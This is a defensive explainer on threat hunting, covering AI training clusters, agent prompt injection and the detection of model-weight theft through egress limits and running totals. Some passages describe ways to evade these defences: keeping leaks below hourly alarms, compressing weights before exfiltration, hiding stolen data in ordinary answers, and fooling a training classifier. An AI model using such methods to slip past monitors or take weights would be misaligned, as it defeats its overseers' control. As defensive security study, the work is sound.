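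The company's hunters find no record of an approved change. They ask the cluster's administrators, who do not recognise the service. The records show that one engineer's account installed it on all three machines within ten minutes, at three in the morning, but the engineer says they were asleep. The hunters now call the incident responders. Splunk recommends escalating as soon as malicious activity looks likely, so the hunters write their report later.

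Daszczyszak and colleagues recommend first working backwards from the suspicious event to find what caused it and, ideally, how the intruder got in. Here the login came from the engineer's own laptop, so the hunter reads the laptop's records next. The hunter then works forwards from the login to find how far the intrusion spread, including every other machine the account has used since.

The hunters keep a timeline of events, lists of the affected machines and accounts, and a map of the connections between them. The responders need these to evict the intruder completely. Splunk also advises saving the queries and their results so that another hunter can repeat the work. If the service had turned out to be an engineer's experiment, the hunters would have recorded that too, so that the next team wouldn't investigate it again. A good query can become a detection rule whatever the hunt finds.

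### Other ways to search

Stacking is one of several methods. The simplest is to search for a known trace, such as an internet address from a report on another company's break-in. This is quick but only works if the attacker has reused something from an earlier attack. According to *Hunt Evil*, the most valuable traces come from the organisation's own earlier incidents, because they tend to be recent and relevant.

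Grouping means looking for several slightly suspicious events close together. A command that lists a machine's users is routine, but if one account runs five different commands of that sort within two minutes, someone may be exploring the machine. Clustering compares accounts or machines on many measurements at once and sorts similar ones together. It can pick out an account whose login times, number of machines and volume of files read are each unremarkable but form a combination seen in no other account.

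For a single number, such as the amount of data a machine sends out each day, hunters can use a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Splunk mentions thresholds of two or three. If outgoing traffic followed a bell curve, a threshold of three would flag about 0.27 percent of machines, or 11 of the 4,000, every day even if there were no intruder. Real traffic tends to have more extreme values than a bell curve, so hunters should expect more than 11.

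Malicious programs often contact an outside server at regular intervals to get instructions. To find these call-backs, hunters list every connection from one machine to one destination and measure the gaps between them. Suppose the gaps are 58, 61, 60, 62 and 59 minutes. The average is 60 minutes and the standard deviation is about 1.6 minutes, less than 3 percent of the average. Someone visiting a website might leave gaps of 1, 3, 2, 190 and 4 minutes, which average 40 minutes with a standard deviation about twice the average.

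Harmless software, such as update checkers and monitoring tools, also connects at regular intervals, so hunters can look for regular connections to a destination that only a few machines contact. An attacker can also add random delays. The intervals between a few connections may then look irregular, but over several weeks hunters may still notice that the machine contacts the same obscure address every day.

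The last method is to trace what caused each event. Every running program, or process, has a parent that started it, and good EDR records include the parent's name and the full command. In an example from Daszczyszak and colleagues, a command window runs a program that is unusual but not obviously malicious. The hunter finds that a known malicious program opened the window, so the new program is almost certainly part of the attack. Their rule of thumb is that anything a malicious event caused is malicious, and anything that came before it is very suspicious.

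### Why most hits are false

Hunters search huge numbers of events for very few malicious ones, so even an accurate test mostly produces false hits. Suppose the company's records contain 100 million events, of which an intruder caused 100. Suppose also that a test catches 99 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of harmless ones. It would flag 99 malicious events and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one hit in a hundred would be real. Spending five minutes on each hit would take one analyst more than 100 working days.

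Two changes help far more than raising the 99 percent:

| Test | Malicious events found | Harmless events flagged | Share of hits that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| The same test, followed by an independent one that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1 in 100 | About 98 | About 100 | About half |
| A stricter test that catches 10% and wrongly flags 1 in 10 million | 10 | About 10 | About half |

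The stricter test misses 90 of the 100 malicious events, but the hunters need only one to begin with, because they can follow its causes and effects to the others. Daszczyszak and colleagues therefore recommend starting with queries that produce few false hits, and looking at chains of connected hits before isolated ones.

The second test removes as many false hits as the table shows only if the two tests make mistakes independently. An administrator's nightly script may trigger both tests for the same reason, and then the second test removes fewer.

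### What it means to find nothing

Most hunts end without an intruder, and how reassuring that is depends on how likely the hunt was to find one. Let p be the chance, before the hunt, that the intruder in the hypothesis is present. Let s be the hunt's sensitivity, the chance that it would find the intruder if there were one. If the hunters find nothing, the remaining chance is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

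The numerator is the chance that an intruder is present and the hunt misses it. The denominator is the total chance of finding nothing. With p at 10 percent and s at 0.6, the result is 0.04 divided by 0.94, or about 4.3 percent. Finding nothing therefore cuts the estimated chance of an intruder by more than half, but that chance is still far too high to rule one out.

Repeating the query on the same records would add almost nothing, because it would miss the same intruder for the same reason. A second hunt that used different records and had an independent 60 percent chance of success would lower the risk to about 1.7 percent.

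Splunk suggests setting a time limit in advance. In its example, a hunter decides that if three days of searching find no malicious activity, "it's probably not occurring". A time limit is sensible, but three days measures effort, while the conclusion depends on the hunt's sensitivity, which is the chance that it would find malicious activity if there were any. If the chance of an intruder was 10 percent before the hunt, malicious activity was probably not occurring even before the search began.

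Sensitivity is hard to know because nobody can count the intruders a hunt missed, and because it is the product of several uncertain rates. If the records capture 90 percent of malicious services, the query picks out 90 percent of those, and the analysts recognise 75 percent of the malicious services it returns, sensitivity is about 0.6. That figure applies only to intruders who install a service. If one intruder in five does, the hunt's sensitivity to all intruders is 0.12, and an empty result lowers a 10 percent risk only to 8.9 percent. Daszczyszak and colleagues give similar reasons for an empty result: hunters may have made the query too specific or searched too short a period, and the attacker may be using another method or may not have reached that part of the network.

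The hunters' colleagues can estimate s by planting harmless imitations of the attack method on real machines, without telling the hunters when or where, and counting how many the hunters find. Daszczyszak and colleagues recommend working with people who imitate attackers to test and refine queries. If the hunters find 12 of 20 planted services, the best estimate of s is 0.6, but with so few trials the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. The chance that an intruder is present after a hunt finds nothing could then be between about 2 and 6 percent.

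The estimate is also probably too high for the intruders who matter most, because the testers imitate methods they already know and have less reason than a spy to study how the company hunts and evade the hunters.

### What each framework adds

Few early hunters had a written method. Daszczyszak and colleagues cite a 2017 SANS survey in which 45 percent of organisations hunted ad hoc and 27 percent used a method they had defined themselves. The published frameworks agree on the basic steps, and each was developed partly to add something earlier ones lacked.

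| Framework | Date | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Sqrrl's hunting loop and maturity model | 2015 | A repeatable cycle, and a scale for judging a team |
| Lee and Bianco's SANS paper | 2016 | Where hypotheses come from and what makes them testable |
| TaHiTI | 2018 | Intelligence about attackers at every stage |
| MITRE's TTP-based hunting | 2019 | A way to work out which records a hunt needs |
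| Splunk's PEAK | 2023 | Separate procedures for three types of hunt |

Sqrrl's loop has four steps: form a hypothesis, investigate it, uncover the attacker's patterns, and use them to improve automatic detection. Sqrrl's maturity model runs from HM0 to HM4. A team at HM0 relies on automatic alerts. At HM1 it searches for known traces, at HM2 it follows procedures that others have published, at HM3 it writes its own procedures, and at HM4 it automates the successful ones. The scale measures what a team can do, so a team could reach HM4 without ever finding an intruder. Amazon Web Services bought Sqrrl in early 2018, and Sqrrl's documents are still online in The ThreatHunting Project's *Sqrrl Archive*.

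A group of Dutch financial institutions created the TaHiTI methodology (Targeted Hunting integrating Threat Intelligence). In *TaHiTI*, Bakker (2018) explains that hunters base their hypotheses on intelligence about attackers and use it again during the investigation to interpret what they find. NVB's *TaHiTI Threat Hunting Methodology* divides a hunt into three phases (Initiate, Hunt and Finalize) and discusses investigation bias. Relying on intelligence suits banks because they share many of the same attackers, but a company with unusual attackers will find fewer reports to use.

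MITRE's method begins with the attacker's techniques. For each one, analysts write a hypothesis, turn it into a general query, and list the records that query requires. After that, they look at what data a particular network collects and narrow the search by time, part of the network, and behaviour. The argument for starting with techniques is that operating systems allow only a limited number of ways to perform an action, so attackers must either reuse known techniques or spend heavily to invent new ones. But the catalogue of known techniques comes from incidents that somebody detected and reported, as Daszczyszak and colleagues acknowledge. A state group with a large budget is the most likely attacker to pay for new techniques.

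David Bianco contributed to both Sqrrl's model and PEAK. According to TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting*, he later said that Sqrrl's model ignored preparation and planning, and that hypothesis-driven hunts are not enough on their own. PEAK divides every hunt into three phases: prepare, execute and act. It also adds two types of hunt to the hypothesis-driven one. In a baseline hunt, the team investigates departures from normal activity. In a model-assisted hunt, the team uses machine learning to find leads, either by training a model on labelled examples of good and bad activity or by having it look for outliers. Labelled examples are often hard to get, and Splunk warns that teams may have to create their own.

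### Hunting without a hypothesis

Bianco's criticism has merit because a hypothesis leads hunters only to what they can already imagine. A team that has never heard of attackers abusing a particular management tool will not write a hypothesis about it. A baseline hunt does not require that knowledge. The team picks a source of records, such as every command that runs on the training machines, works out what is usual, and investigates anything unusual.

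Splunk recommends using 30 to 90 days of data for most sources and making a separate baseline for each group of similar machines. The team first lists what each field in the records means, then summarises its usual values. If an intruder was already present during that period, their activity can become part of the baseline. Comparing similar machines with each other reduces this risk, unless the intruder has reached all of them.

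False leads are the larger problem. If hunters examine 40 fields and each contains 25 rare values, they have 1,000 leads, which would take one person about four weeks to check at ten minutes each. Daszczyszak and colleagues think defining normal behaviour on a large company's network is often futile because users and administrators vary so much. That objection is strong for staff laptops but much weaker for thousands of machines that share a template and run the same few programs.

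Interviews suggest that working hunters rely on baselines more than the written methods imply. Maxam and Davis spoke to 11 threat hunters who work for the US Department of Homeland Security, mostly on other organisations' networks. Six of the 11 had previously worked with the interviewer. Eight described spending the first one to three days of a one- to four-week visit learning what was normal on an unfamiliar network. Hunters who already know their own network have less need for those days. Some teams wrote hypotheses while planning, some wrote them after arriving, and some used none.

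Software can also generate hypotheses. *APThreatHunter* (Abdelwahed, Shafee and Espasa, 2025) uses an automated planner to work out what an attacker could do next on an Android phone, and aims to remove the analyst's bias. The planner can combine only the actions its makers described to it, so its hypotheses are still limited by what people thought to include.

Splunk recommends a baseline hunt when a data source is new to the team, and another from time to time as normal activity changes. A company with limited time can reasonably start with the sources that are newest to its team. Hunters can base their next hypothesis on a value that nobody can explain, such as a service found on only three of 4,000 machines.

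## What do hunters look for in systems that host AI?

Hunters in systems that host AI mostly look for stolen credentials, unfamiliar programs and unexpected connections, as they would in any company. The main difference is what counts as normal. A training cluster moves huge amounts of data every day, runs newly written programs, and often has little security software on its machines.

### How AI clusters differ from office networks

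The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's standard security controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. It divides a cluster into four zones, for user access, management, computing and data storage. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. Yang Guo of NIST explained in HPCwire's *Top HPC Players Creating New Security Architecture Amid Neglect* (2023) that machines within each zone are more uniform. This uniformity is a hunter's main advantage here because it makes stacking useful.

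Hunters need to search every machine in a group, even if the machines are identical, because an intruder may be on only one of them. Identical machines do share their flaws, and the draft suggests that scanning one may be enough to find the known ones.

Other features of a cluster make hunting harder. Guo and colleagues warn that its data flows can overwhelm ordinary network monitoring tools, and suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic to avoid slowing the original. Researchers constantly write and install their own software, so a list of approved programs may be impractical. Operators often set login sessions to never expire, because having to log in again could interrupt a long job. An intruder who takes over an open session may therefore never create a login record. Some machines have no disks, and lose their logs if the central logging service fails.

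Many training clusters also use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without going through the operating system. EDR gets most of its records from the operating system, so it may miss data moved this way. Performance tools have a similar gap. The system in *SysOM-AI* (2026) can detect slow communication between GPUs, but it cannot trace the cause of an RDMA problem without extra network instrumentation.

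Monitoring also uses computing time. At a 2022 conference, Guo said many vendors resist security changes that slow the system, according to Dark Reading's *Security is a second class citizen in high performance computing*. The fastest version of *ShadowScope* (2025), an experimental monitor for GPU programs, reduces performance by 4.6 percent, which for the hypothetical company with 4,000 GPU machines would be like losing 184 of them. Operators also haven't settled what to record. In slides from late 2025, the US security company ShorePoint was still asking which events are the most valuable.

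### Accounts and the cloud control plane

An intruder with a stolen key usually checks that it works and then explores what it can access. *Tracking TeamPCP*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes this pattern in several intrusions the company helped investigate. The attackers tested keys with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that checks with the cloud provider whether a key is still valid. They were listing the victims' users, machines, databases and stored secrets as little as 24 hours after the theft.

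The cloud's audit log records these requests, along with the key, the source address and the name of the program. An automated program's key normally makes the same few requests from the same few addresses. Hunters can search the log for keys that last week made a type of request they had not made in the previous 90 days, starting with any that also used a new network. A match can be harmless, since a new deployment tool would produce the same result and security teams run TruffleHog themselves.

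Wiz points out that logs of access to stored files are often off by default, so hunters may see that an intruder listed the storage folders but not which files the intruder read. Login records can also miss an intruder who uses a stolen access token, because a program that presents a valid token may not need to log in. MITRE lists stolen access tokens among TeamPCP's methods.

### Code, packages and build systems

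Build systems automatically test and package new code. They often hold credentials for publishing software or accessing the cloud, so an attacker may try to change the build instructions. Wiz found that TeamPCP used stolen GitHub tokens to propose code changes containing new build instructions. Running those instructions probably gave the attackers access to the repository's secrets. The attackers then deleted the logs, and in some cases copied many repositories at once.

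Hunters can search GitHub's audit log for tokens that added build instructions, ran them and deleted the log of the run within a day. Engineers change build instructions from time to time, but few people have a reason to delete the log of a run that has just finished. Some matches will come from engineers tidying up after a failed test.

Deletion removes the best evidence of what the instructions did and leaves only a record of the deletion. GitHub's audit log also omits IP addresses unless the owner chooses to include them, so hunters may not know where the request came from.

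### Schedulers, containers and notebooks

An attacker who reaches a cluster may start a container, a program bundled with the files it needs. Most containers have limited access to the machine they run on, but a privileged container can control that machine. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malware in the tampered LiteLLM packages created privileged containers if it found a usable Kubernetes credential.

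Kubernetes can record each new container in its audit log. Hunters search the log for accounts that started privileged containers in the past month and compare those accounts with an approved list. Many of the containers will be harmless, because GPU drivers and monitoring tools often need the same privileges. Those tools usually start on every machine after an update, so a privileged container that a researcher's account started on only three machines deserves attention.

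The audit log records little of what happens inside a container afterwards. Researchers often work in notebooks, which are web pages where they run code a few lines at a time, and a notebook may run for weeks as a single program. On a Ray cluster without passwords, hunters cannot reliably tell from the job history who submitted a job.

GPU measurements can fill part of this gap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises training. On data-centre machines with several GPUs, it correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of workloads of types it had not seen before. On single GPUs, attempts to disguise training succeeded 6.2 percent of the time on average. Detection fell below 50 percent for only one method, in which evaders who knew the classifier trained a small addition to a model instead of the whole model. A hunter could use such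 a tool to find training on machines reserved for inference, but it would not distinguish a thief's training job from an employee's.

### Data stores and model registries

An intruder who can write to a model registry could replace a model with an altered copy, which inference servers would then load. Hunters can check for this by comparing the hash of each model in service with the hash recorded at the end of training. Engineers often convert models to a more compact number format, which also changes the hash, so hunters need a record of those conversions. Normally a training job writes the model file once and an automated release process copies it, so hunters can also list every registry change made by an account other than the release process's.

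It makes sense for hunters to check the integrity of only the models in service, since Guo and colleagues say regular integrity checks of a cluster's entire file system are infeasible. At two gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about eight minutes, while hashing 50 petabytes of storage would take more than nine months.

A matching hash shows only that the model file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. The check would miss tampering during training, or by an intruder who changed both the model and the recorded hash. Companies can reduce the second risk by keeping the hashes where registry administrators cannot edit them.

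Hunters can check ordinary software more rigorously than model weights because they can compare it with its source code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the maintainers compared earlier releases with the public source code after the attack. Weights have no readable source, and repeating the training would be expensive and might not produce identical numbers. Hunters can also find signs of bulk copying of weights in storage logs, although detecting that theft requires other methods as well.

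### Inference servers and API keys

The theft of an API key often shows up first in spending. Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*), and some businesses lost up to $1 million (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). At $100,000 a day, a company that checks its spending daily could lose that much before noticing. Hourly checks would reduce the loss to about $4,200.

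A customer-service program normally uses its API key to call one or two models from a few servers, and is busiest at the same times each day. Hunters can look for keys that were used to call a new model, were used from a new network, or had five times their usual usage. A product launch or a researcher's test of a new model could also cause any of these changes. A thief who makes only a few calls is harder to find, especially if several applications share the key.

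The servers mostly answer requests and start few connections. Hunters can list the outside addresses to which each server started a connection and look for those that only one or two servers use, as in the RAGFlow case. Downloads of new models are a common harmless cause of such connections. Servers that let models browse the web don't have this clear pattern.

Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* recommends sending all model requests through a central gateway, such as LiteLLM, which can log the prompts. That gives hunters a much better record, but Trend Micro points out that a gateway holding many API keys and cloud credentials is a valuable target. Fadilpašić reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (July 2026) that attackers were using such gateways to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder who controls the gateway may also be able to alter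 its logs, so hunters should compare them with the model provider's usage records.

### Hypervisors, firmware and management controllers

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Firmware is software built into hardware, including management controllers. An intruder at either level can control the operating system above it without EDR recording anything.

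Hunters rely on the hypervisor's login records and on traffic in the management network. Administrators normally connect from a few dedicated machines. CraftedSignal, a feed of security alerts, lists a rule for ESXi, a widely used hypervisor. The rule flags a machine if its most powerful account logs in from many addresses within a short time. Several administrators fixing an outage together could trigger it, and it would miss an intruder working from one administrator's computer. Hunters can also check for connections to a management controller from outside the management network, which should almost never happen.

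Hunters compare firmware versions and hashes across machines of the same model. A replacement part with newer firmware is a common innocent cause of a mismatch. This method can miss malicious firmware, which can report the version hunters expect. Reading the chip through a separate hardware connection avoids the problem but is too slow for a whole fleet. If 10 machines in a fleet of 4,000 had altered firmware, examining 100 at random would have only a 22 percent chance of including any of them.

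### AI agents

Companies let AI agents read documents, run commands and use engineers' credentials. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, by placing instructions in text the agent will read. Red Canary describes an attack in which an agent with access to both public and private GitHub repositories copied private data into a public one. Attackers also distribute malicious add-ons. Google Threat Intelligence Group found add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw that contained hidden routines for running commands on the user's machine.

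In ordinary work, a coding agent may open a command window, read a settings folder and contact a new website, which would look suspicious if a program on a web server did it. Red Canary therefore recommends looking for sequences of actions within a short time. Hunters could search for agents that read text from outside the company, opened a credential file they had not used before, and then wrote to a public place, all within ten minutes. The evidence comes from logs of the agents' tool use, the programs they started and the files they opened.

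In a hypothetical example, agents run 10,000 sessions a day. Five percent include outside text, 2 percent open an unfamiliar credential file and 1 percent write to a public place. If these actions were unrelated, an innocent session would include all three about once every ten days. The combination would be more common in practice, because an agent preparing a public software release might need to do all three. Hunters can check the prompt history to see whether an engineer asked for the release. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, two coding agents, keep this history in files on the user's machine.

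An intruder on a machine that runs an AI agent may be able to edit the agent's history. If the agent uses an engineer's credentials, its actions appear in other logs as the engineer's. The same malicious text can also lead an agent to act differently on different occasions, so a search for the exact steps of one attack may miss the next.

Messages between agents are even harder to monitor. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found little work on attacks through these messages. Most of the defences it reviewed act before the model processes its input, and a minority monitor what happens afterwards. Hunters need that later monitoring because they search for attacks that got past the earlier defences.

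### A hunt for a poisoned package

The public evidence from the LiteLLM attack is detailed enough to illustrate a complete hunt. Suppose the hypothetical company learns of the attack on the evening of March 24, 2026. Its hunters start with Datadog's published description of the malware's behaviour. The malware collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an outside address. It also installed a background service called "sysmon" and regularly checked a second address for more programs to run.

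The hunters hypothesize that at least one of the company's build machines installed and ran a tampered version that day and had its keys stolen. The table lists their questions in order, with invented results.

| Question | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which build jobs installed a tampered version? | Build logs | 40 of 6,000 jobs; another 15 have no log |
| Which of the 40 probably ran it? | Version numbers, process records | 34 |
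| Which of those contacted a suspicious new address? | DNS and network records | 22 |
| Which of those read cloud secrets in an unusual way? | Cloud audit log | 5 |
| Whose keys did someone use elsewhere later? | Cloud and GitHub audit logs | 2 |

To answer the first question, the hunters search for LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They cannot limit the search to teams that chose LiteLLM, because other packages may have installed it automatically. LiteLLM published user-written scripts that search build logs for the two versions. By default, the scripts ignore jobs that started after 12:44 UTC, although the page with the scripts warns people who installed the package as late as 16:00. The scripts also treat a job with no log as clean. The hunters therefore extend the search period and list the 15 jobs without logs separately.

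The LiteLLM version number helps show whether the malware ran. Version 1.82.7 ran it only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, while 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* notes that monitoring that waits for a program to load LiteLLM would miss malware launched when Python starts. Datadog advises against assuming a machine is safe just because nobody can prove the malware ran.

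Next the hunters look for the addresses on Datadog's list. The address that received the stolen data resembled the project's own, so someone skimming the records could overlook it. The hunters also list every new address that the build machines contacted that day. This search would work even before anyone published the attackers' addresses, because build machines normally contact the same few code and package sites. It can still miss data sent to a familiar site such as GitHub. Earlier malware in the campaign could upload stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account if its first route failed.

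Datadog suggests checking for cloud secret requests from a program that identifies itself as Python's basic web library. These requests stand out because cloud tools usually identify themselves differently. However, an engineer's own script may look the same, and an attacker can make a program report any name.

The hunters use the shrinking numbers to decide where to look first, but they can't rule out the other jobs. A machine may show no suspicious connection because it kept no DNS records. The company therefore replaces every key that any of the 40 jobs, or the 15 jobs without logs, could reach.

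Finally, the hunters check what the thieves did with the keys. They search each exposed key's activity after the installation for unfamiliar networks, VPN services and large numbers of requests for secrets or files. They also look for bulk copying of code and for new keys that the exposed accounts created.

According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, attackers obtained one of the European Commission's AWS keys on March 19 through the tampered Trivy scanner. They used it to add a new key to an existing user to avoid detection. The first alerts came on March 24, and the attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Cancelling only the original key would have left them with the second. A hunt for new keys on existing users might have found them earlier, although it would also have returned keys that staff had created as routine replacements.

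Hunters should search for more than TeamPCP's known tools and addresses, because Wiz could not rule out that other groups had received the stolen keys. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a rival program that removes TeamPCP from infected systems and steals credentials itself, so the absence of TeamPCP's files may mean that another attacker has replaced it.

TeamPCP was also unusually easy to hunt because it worked fast, used well-known tools and gave its resources names such as "massive-exfil". A patient spy could wait a month, connect from a plausible network and read a single secret, and most of these queries would return nothing unusual.

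### Insiders and the surveillance of staff

When a key is used in an unusual way, hunters can ask its owner whether they made the requests. If the owner is the suspect, hunters can't rely on the answer, so they compare the activity with the person's work, using project lists, support requests and on-call schedules. A useful query looks for people who opened files from a project they had never worked on and then uploaded data to a personal account. Matches may be innocent, since the person may have been reviewing a colleague's code or changing teams, and the upload may have been a personal document such as a tax form.

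Comparing people's activity with their own past behaviour can miss a slow theft. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year, so by the end the uploads would have looked routine for his account. Comparing him with other engineers in the same job would have been more useful. Searching for the hashes of the original files would also have missed the theft, because Ding had converted the material to PDFs.

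Thieves are rare, so most people a query flags will be honest. A hit is a reason to check the project records, but it is far too little evidence for an accusation.

The alternatives to monitoring have drawbacks too. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) argues that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Thiergart also says that US security clearances are too slow for the industry, and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens. Using nationality as a warning sign would therefore put many honest people under suspicion, so hunters have good reason to base their queries on behaviour.

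Staff may reasonably object that a detailed baseline is surveillance, because it records what they open, when they work and where they send files. It could reveal an illness, a job search or contact with a union. It could also expose an employee who is reporting a safety problem to a regulator, because collecting documents and sending them outside the company looks much like theft. Employees who expect to be identified may not report safety problems.

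Employers usually limit the harm from monitoring staff by telling them what is recorded and why, covering only work accounts and devices, and deleting the records after a fixed period. They can replace names with codes until a second person, often a lawyer, agrees that the evidence justifies identifying someone. They can bar managers from using the results to judge performance. They can also log the hunters' own searches, since a hunter with access to everyone's records could misuse them.

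These safeguards may help a thief slightly, because someone who knows that the company records uploads may photograph the screen instead. The company can reduce this problem by announcing what kinds of records it keeps but not the queries it runs on them. It can also exclude official whistleblowing channels from its searches at little risk, because a thief gains almost nothing by sending stolen files to a regulator.

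## Can hunters detect the theft of model weights?

Hunters have a good chance of detecting the theft of a large model over a network, because the thief has to move a lot of data and that takes time. Their chances are lower if the thief is patient, and poor if the target is a small secret such as a password, which fits into a few messages. The evidence for this comes from arithmetic, proofs and experiments, since nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights.

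### How an egress limit buys time

A thief would need about 4.4 hours to send out 2 terabytes of weights over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, and 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second at either speed. Companies can use this difference in size by setting an egress limit, which caps the amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights.

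| Speed available to the thief | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 99% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 91% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | Less than 0.01% |

The last column uses a formula from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). If the defenders have the same chance p of noticing the thief each day, the thief stays unnoticed for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. The table uses an invented value of 5 percent for p. Extra days help the defenders only if a search can succeed after earlier ones have failed.

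*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) sorts thefts by how much time they leave for a response. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, one that takes days or weeks leaves time for an investigation, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. An egress limit is meant to make fast thefts impossible, so it has to cover all the servers together. If 1,000 servers each had their own limit of 10 megabits a second, a thief who controlled all of them could take 2 terabytes in 27 minutes.

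Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for limits on outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Counting outgoing data is simple enough that devices separate from the servers can do it. Greenblatt suggests splitting the fibre-optic cable and attaching several independent counters, so that an intruder who controls every server still cannot change the count. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, guessed that limits had a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. Limits would not stop an intruder from using the model on the company's own servers.

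A company cannot set the limit below the amount of data its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a thief who used all of a limit set at that level could take the model in about a day. As a reader of the post objected, this would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would notice. Rinberg agreed that the thief can use only the gap between normal traffic and the limit. If normal traffic were 1 terabyte a day and the limit were 20 percent higher, stealing 2 terabytes would take ten days.

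The company can lower the limit further by compressing answers before they leave and decompressing them outside. Ordinary compression software shrinks text to about a third of its size. Software that uses a language model to predict the text shrinks Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of their size, and Rinberg's post reports that real chatbot conversations shrink to between 9 and 18 percent. At a tenth, 1 terabyte of answers a day becomes 100 gigabytes, so a thief using the whole limit would need 20 days to take 2 terabytes.

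Rinberg also tested a more extreme method, in which a weaker model outside the limit drafts an answer and improves it using ten yes-or-no replies from the strong model. The messages were at least 250 times smaller than the text they replaced. But the weaker model solved only 7 to 72 percent of the problems it had first got wrong, depending on the test, so the method is not ready for customers.

### What Anthropic has described

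Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic considers these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other security measures. It expects to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising its systems in other ways. It may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic added that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

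To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data leaves its internal systems, and it says this work also improved detection and response. The document gives no figures for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. The document says the security standard was not meant to stop advanced persistent threats or state attackers who target the company specifically.

Anthropic combines the limits with two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Hunters could compare those approvals with the storage logs. A server normally reads the weights when it starts, so a full read that matches neither an approval nor a server start deserves investigation, though the cause could be harmless, such as an automated backup.

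### Why hunters should add up small leaks

A thief can respond to an egress limit by sending data more slowly. Suppose a group of inference servers normally sends out 50 gigabytes an hour, with a standard deviation of 5 gigabytes. A thief who adds 1 gigabyte an hour needs 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, to take 2 terabytes. An hourly alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 65 gigabytes, so the extra gigabyte would hardly ever trigger it.

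A running total makes the same leak visible, because the excess from the theft grows in proportion to the number of hours, while random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number. After 225 hours, the excess is 225 gigabytes and the standard deviation of the total is 75 gigabytes (5 times the square root of 225), so the total is three standard deviations above normal. Hunters could notice the theft after a little over nine days, when the thief had 11 percent of the weights.

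This calculation assumes that the hunters know the true average and that one hour's traffic does not affect the next. A 2 percent rise in business would produce the same excess as the thief. Hunters can reduce this problem by comparing the data that left with the answers the company billed for, since new customers raise both figures but a copy of the weights sent separately raises only the first. Rinberg and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the network blocks any outgoing message that does not match an incoming request.

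Hunters also have to choose which evidence to add together. A thief may send everything through a single customer account or spread it across every account on one machine, and Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no single way of pooling the evidence suits every attack. A company can keep separate totals for each server, account and destination as well as for the whole fleet, but each additional total adds another source of false alarms.

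### What if the thief shrinks the weights first?

Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress its weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, which could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. They ran their full tests only on small models, but their results suggest that larger ones may be easier to compress, so companies should account for the compressed size when they set egress limits.

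The same study tested three defences. One was extra training to make the weights harder to compress, but it raised the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. Another was to rearrange the weights regularly, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers found that a thief could still easily recover one layer of the model, although recovering the whole model was much harder.

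The researchers favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. Adding a 128-bit code to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but if a stolen model turns up elsewhere, hunters can use the code to work out which server to examine and which period of its records to search.

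### The channel that has to stay open

A company can close or restrict most of an inference server's connections, but the server has to answer customers. An intruder who controls the server could use steganography to hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers, and an accomplice with a customer account could collect those answers. Filters can catch answers that contain strange text, but a capable attacker would keep the text natural.

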